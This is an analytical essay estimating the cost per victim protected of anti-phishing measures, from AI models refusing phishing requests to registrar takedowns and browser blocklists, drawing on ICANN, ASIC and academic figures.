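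If each mistake costs the user 50 cents' worth of time and the filter costs a hundredth of a cent per request, the total is about $5,100. The filter refuses the request before anyone has received a message, so t is 100%. But s is probably low, because a refused attacker can use a phishing kit or, as Ji and colleagues point out, switch to an open-source or uncensored model. If 5% of refused attackers give up, the filter protects about 50 of the 1,000 victims, at $103 each. All these inputs are assumptions.

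Checking the whole account before refusing a request greatly reduces mistaken refusals. Suppose each flagged request triggers a one-cent automated check of the account's age, its other requests and its links to banned accounts. If this check clears 95% of the honest requests and mistakenly clears 10% of the phishing ones, the operator refuses about 500 honest requests and 89 phishing requests, or fewer than six honest requests for each phishing request refused. The cost falls to about $10 per victim protected.

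Banning an account is more serious than refusing one request, and six mistaken bans for every phisher would be too many. Having a person spend ten minutes on each of the 589 remaining accounts before deciding whether to ban it would take about 98 hours. At $30 an hour, the cost rises to about $71 per victim protected, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. The operator therefore has good reason to leave most refusals to software and save its investigators for accounts that look like part of something larger.

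### Finding fake sites and removing them

Kaur and colleagues used the scam detector ReDence to investigate 552,809 working websites, of which 4,042 were confirmed as scams. In an earlier test, ReDence took a median of 43.8 seconds per site. At that speed, the investigations would take 6,726 hours in total, or about 1.7 hours per confirmed scam. Most of that time would go to checking honest sites, since only about 1 site in 137 was a scam.

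The average investigation may have taken longer than the median, but it took at most about four hours per scam. The researchers' two workstations could run only 24 investigations at once, which limited the total to 16,128 hours over 28 days. Because so many investigations ran at the same time, the computing cost only about $2,000, or 50 cents per scam, assuming each workstation costs $1.50 an hour.

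Checking 552,809 sites would have cost much more a few years ago. *Detecting Phishing Sites Using ChatGPT* (2023) reports average costs of 0.8 to 17.9 cents per website, depending on the OpenAI model used. At those prices, the total would be between about $4,400 and $99,000, or up to $24 per scam found.

Paying people to check flagged sites is now the larger expense. ReDence wrongly flagged 12 sites, which the researchers found by checking all 4,054 flagged sites by hand. If each check takes five minutes at $30 an hour, checking them all costs about $10,100, or roughly $845 per mistake found. Checking every site costs more than it saves unless a wrongful suspension costs an honest business more than that, though hosts may be slower to act on unchecked reports.

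Then someone at the host or registrar has to deal with the report. In the Secure Domain Foundation's *The Cost of Doing Nothing* (2015), registrars reported spending between 15 minutes and 10 hours, and between 80 cents and about $65, on each complaint. If the shortest time goes with the lowest cost and the longest with the highest, that is only $3.20 to $6.50 per hour of work, so some of the companies probably left out part of the cost. Few companies answered the survey, and the figures are more than ten years old, but there seem to be no better ones.

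Registrars also have to read many reports that don't lead to a confirmed case. In *Namecheap phishing report data for 2025*, Levy (2026) passed on Namecheap's figures to an ICANN working group. They work out to about 3.7 reports for every confirmed case. If each report took 15 minutes to read, a year's reports would occupy about 60 full-time employees. At $30 an hour, their work would cost only about 12 cents a year for each of the 27 million domains that Namecheap and its sister registrar manage.

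Levy works for Tucows, a large domain registrar. One of the company's registrars received 98,212 complaints marked as phishing in 2025, but only 8,291 were about phishing, according to Levy's *SME, weighing in (fork)* (2026). The rest included sales inquiries, requests for technical support and disputes over who owned a domain. Staff can presumably discard a sales inquiry in seconds, so a cost estimate should not count each of these as a full investigation.

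Suppose a host or registrar spends $20 on each report. Including computing and manual checks, handling 100 sites then costs about $2,300. Companies confirmed that ReDence's reports had helped them take down 583 of the 4,042 sites, so coverage is 14%. The median time before a site became unreachable was about 40 hours for fake banks and 138 hours for fake shops. If 30% of victims would have arrived after a site went down, and half the attackers give up, the removals protect about 22 people at $106 each.

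A professional takedown service costs more per site but removes more of them. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, hired Netcraft for about a year from 30 June 2023 under a contract worth A$2.316 million, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *ASIC flexes muscles in scam and phishing takedowns* (2023). ASIC (2024) counted more than 7,300 sites removed in that first year, which works out at about A$317 (roughly US$200) each. This price includes finding some of the sites, but not ASIC's staff time. Most of the sites were fake investment platforms, which may be harder to remove than phishing pages.

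Netcraft told the ICANN working group that it had reported 261,995 confirmed phishing domains in 2025 and that only 0.34% were still awaiting action. With coverage that high and the other assumptions unchanged, removing 100 sites protects about 150 people at roughly $134 per person, even though each site costs about nine times as much to remove as in the first calculation. The price may have changed since. ASIC (2026) reports more than 19,400 removals in the year to June 2026, up 182%, but that count includes social media advertisements, and ASIC does not give the cost.

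### Warning people in the browser

Suppose that 100 victims would visit a group of fake pages at an even rate over 21 hours, and that a blocklist starts warning visitors to 33% of the pages after nine hours. The warnings would spare about 19 people (100 × 0.33 × 12/21).

The 21 hours and the nine hours come from *Sunrise to Sunset*, and the 33% is Google's coverage in the ReDence study. But Google covered only 16.3% at the first check and took a week to reach 33%. Victims also arrive unevenly, and in *Sunrise to Sunset* only 37% of them came after the first report. Using 16.3% and 37%, the warnings spare six people out of 100 instead of 19.

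Neither Google nor Microsoft publishes what its blocklist costs, so these costs are guesses. If the operator spends $10 for every phishing site in circulation, and wrongly lists one legitimate site for every 100 phishing sites at a cost of $500 to its owner, the total for 100 attacks is $1,500. If half the attackers give up, the warnings protect about 94 of the 1,000 victims at $16 each, or about 30 at $50 each with the less favourable figures.

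MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* cites an old estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that spam costs the world $20 billion a year, for things like mail filtering and storage. It contrasts this with Grum, a network of infected computers that sent nearly a fifth of the world's spam and earned its operators nearly $3 million a year. Grum's proportional share of the cost would be almost $4 billion, more than a thousand times what its operators earned.

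*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) made a wider comparison after Britain's defence ministry asked for figures it could trust. Clayton (2020), a co-author, puts losses from purely digital crimes at about 10 cents per person and spending on defence at about $100 per person. A 2019 repeat of the study gave much the same result.

These comparisons count only what criminals took while the defences were working, so they make defence look more wasteful than it is. If everyone switched off their spam filters to save $20 billion, spammers would earn far more than they do now. The 10-cent figure also leaves out most of the crime relevant here, because Clayton counts bank fraud and similar crimes that have moved online separately, at tens of dollars per person.

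### When the ranking changes

The table brings the examples together. Each column covers 100 attacks that would otherwise have 1,000 victims.

| | Model refuses | Model refuses after account check | Hosts and registrars remove sites | Browser warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $5,100 (assumed) | $450 (assumed) | $2,300 (mostly assumed) | $1,500 (assumed) |
| Coverage | 99% (assumed) | 89% (assumed) | 14% (measured) | 33% (measured after a week) |
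| Victims who would arrive later | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) | 57% (partly measured) |
| Attackers who give up | 5% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Victims protected | 50 | 45 | 22 | 94 |
| Cost per victim protected | $103 | $10 | $106 | $16 |

The cost comparison depends heavily on the share of attackers assumed to give up. The examples assume that 5% give up when a model refuses them, because they can try another model within minutes. They assume 50% at the other layers, because an attacker whose page is blocked has already sent out messages that point to it and has to start again. If a third of refused attackers gave up, simple refusals would cost about the same per victim as browser warnings. If fewer than about 3% did, even refusals with an account check would cost more than the warnings.

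The cost of annoying honest users matters almost as much. A user who only has to reword a request might lose 5 cents' worth of time instead of 50. Simple refusals would then cost about $12 per victim protected, less than the browser warnings cost.

A filter can also be much cheaper if it looks for something that honest people rarely want. If 1 in 100 requests to copy a bank's login page came from a phisher, the same filter would refuse one honest request for each phishing request it caught, at a cost of about $1 per victim protected. The cost would be about $10 even if only 1 in 200 refused attackers gave up. This is a good reason to filter requests to copy login pages but not requests for ordinary emails, although a refusal that keeps a web designer from finishing a job costs the designer more than 50 cents.

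Hosts and registrars do badly in the example because they act late and on few of the reports. If they caught 60% of fake sites before anyone could visit them, for the same money, the cost would fall from $106 to about $8. *INFERMAL* notes that the .eu, .nl and .be registries already try to act this early, using machine learning to spot suspicious names at registration. It also cites a warning that attackers can spread their purchases over several days to evade systems that look for bulk buying.

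Checking a customer's other domains would also help. If one $20 investigation dealt with ten linked sites, the cost would fall to about $23 per victim, plus the cost of the extra checks.

Browser warnings lose their cost advantage against scams that don't ask for a password. Google initially warned about only 7.9% of those sites. If victims reached them on the same timeline as phishing sites, with 37% arriving after the warning appeared, the warnings would cost about $103 per victim protected.

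The figures are averages, so they are a poor guide to how much protection additional spending would buy. Browser makers already run their blocklists, so adding another source of reports might protect many people at little cost. Halving a mature filter's remaining errors, however, could cost far more than building the filter did.

### Who pays and who benefits

A registrar that investigates complaints has a financial reason to keep phishers out. If it earns $1 on a cheap name and spends $20 investigating a complaint, one complaint uses up the profit on 20 names. A registrar that ignores complaints keeps the $1. Tucows' *A Well-Lit DNS* says that lax registrars and registries profit from abuse, avoid the cost of enforcement and rarely face consequences from ICANN. Tucows competes with such companies, but its reasoning seems right.

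The Secure Domain Foundation wanted to show that prevention pays for itself. In its survey, a registrar that screened its customers managed five times as many domains as one that only reacted to complaints, but received only slightly more than twice as many complaints. The reactive registrar therefore received almost two and a half times as many complaints per domain. But this compares only two companies, and some of the phishers whom the screening registrar turned away may have gone to the other. If so, screening saved that registrar money without reducing phishing.

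Stolen cards give registrars little further reason to screen. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the registrar has to refund it and pay a fee, which one company put at 14 euros. Most of those surveyed considered this a minor problem, though frequent disputes can raise a registrar's processing fees on all card payments.

A bank that buys takedowns can also benefit when its attackers only move to another bank. In that case, it can treat s in the formula as close to 100%, while for the public s may be close to zero. Banks may therefore pay for takedowns that do little for the public and be reluctant to pay for tools that protect everyone's customers.

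Good reports shift some of the work from hosts to the people who write them. Twelve hosting companies gave Kaur and colleagues feedback on reports about 104 sites, and said the organised evidence reduced the time and effort needed to assess them. Registrars in the 2015 survey also thought a standard complaint form would save them money. But somebody has to pay for finding the evidence, and in Australia the government does. This makes sense because the people it protects could not easily organise to buy the service themselves.

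An AI company pays to run its filters and loses some of the customers it wrongly refuses, while most of the people it protects are not its customers. A browser maker protects its own users, who might leave if they kept losing money to attacks.

### Costs that nobody has published

There seem to be no public figures for what AI companies spend on filters and investigators against phishing, or for how many honest requests they refuse for each phishing request they stop. Nobody has measured how much a user loses from a wrongful refusal, or how many refused phishers give up. Depending on these numbers, stopping phishing at the model could cost a few dollars per victim or more than a thousand.

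Figures are missing for what browser blocklists cost to run, how many legitimate sites they block and how much those sites lose in sales. Researchers have measured in some detail what share of malicious sites the lists cover and how long they take to add new ones, but have rarely been able to count victims.

Security companies publish estimates of the harm from cybercrime, but these are a poor source. Ross Anderson, who led the 2012 study "Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime", told MIT Technology Review that many such reports are basically marketing by organisations with an interest in frightening people.

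Registrars could fill some of the gaps from their own records. In April 2026 Eberhard Lisse, a member of ICANN's technical community, asked Levy what each reported domain costs and how much the proposed check of linked domains would add, but the published discussion ends without an answer. Naoum Mengoudis, a Greek police officer, had asked how many of the confirmed phishing domains belonged to the same customers, since dealing with those domains together could save registrars from later complaints. Levy called such questions reasonable but said they weren't very relevant to the group's task, and had no more data to share.

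If most confirmed domains belong to repeat customers, the new checks could save registrars as much work as they add. If most belong to customers with only one domain, registrars would be right to complain about the extra work. GNSO's draft includes a recommendation on measuring how well the policy works. Registrars could help by recording the staff time spent on each case and the number of linked domains found, starting before the new duty takes effect.
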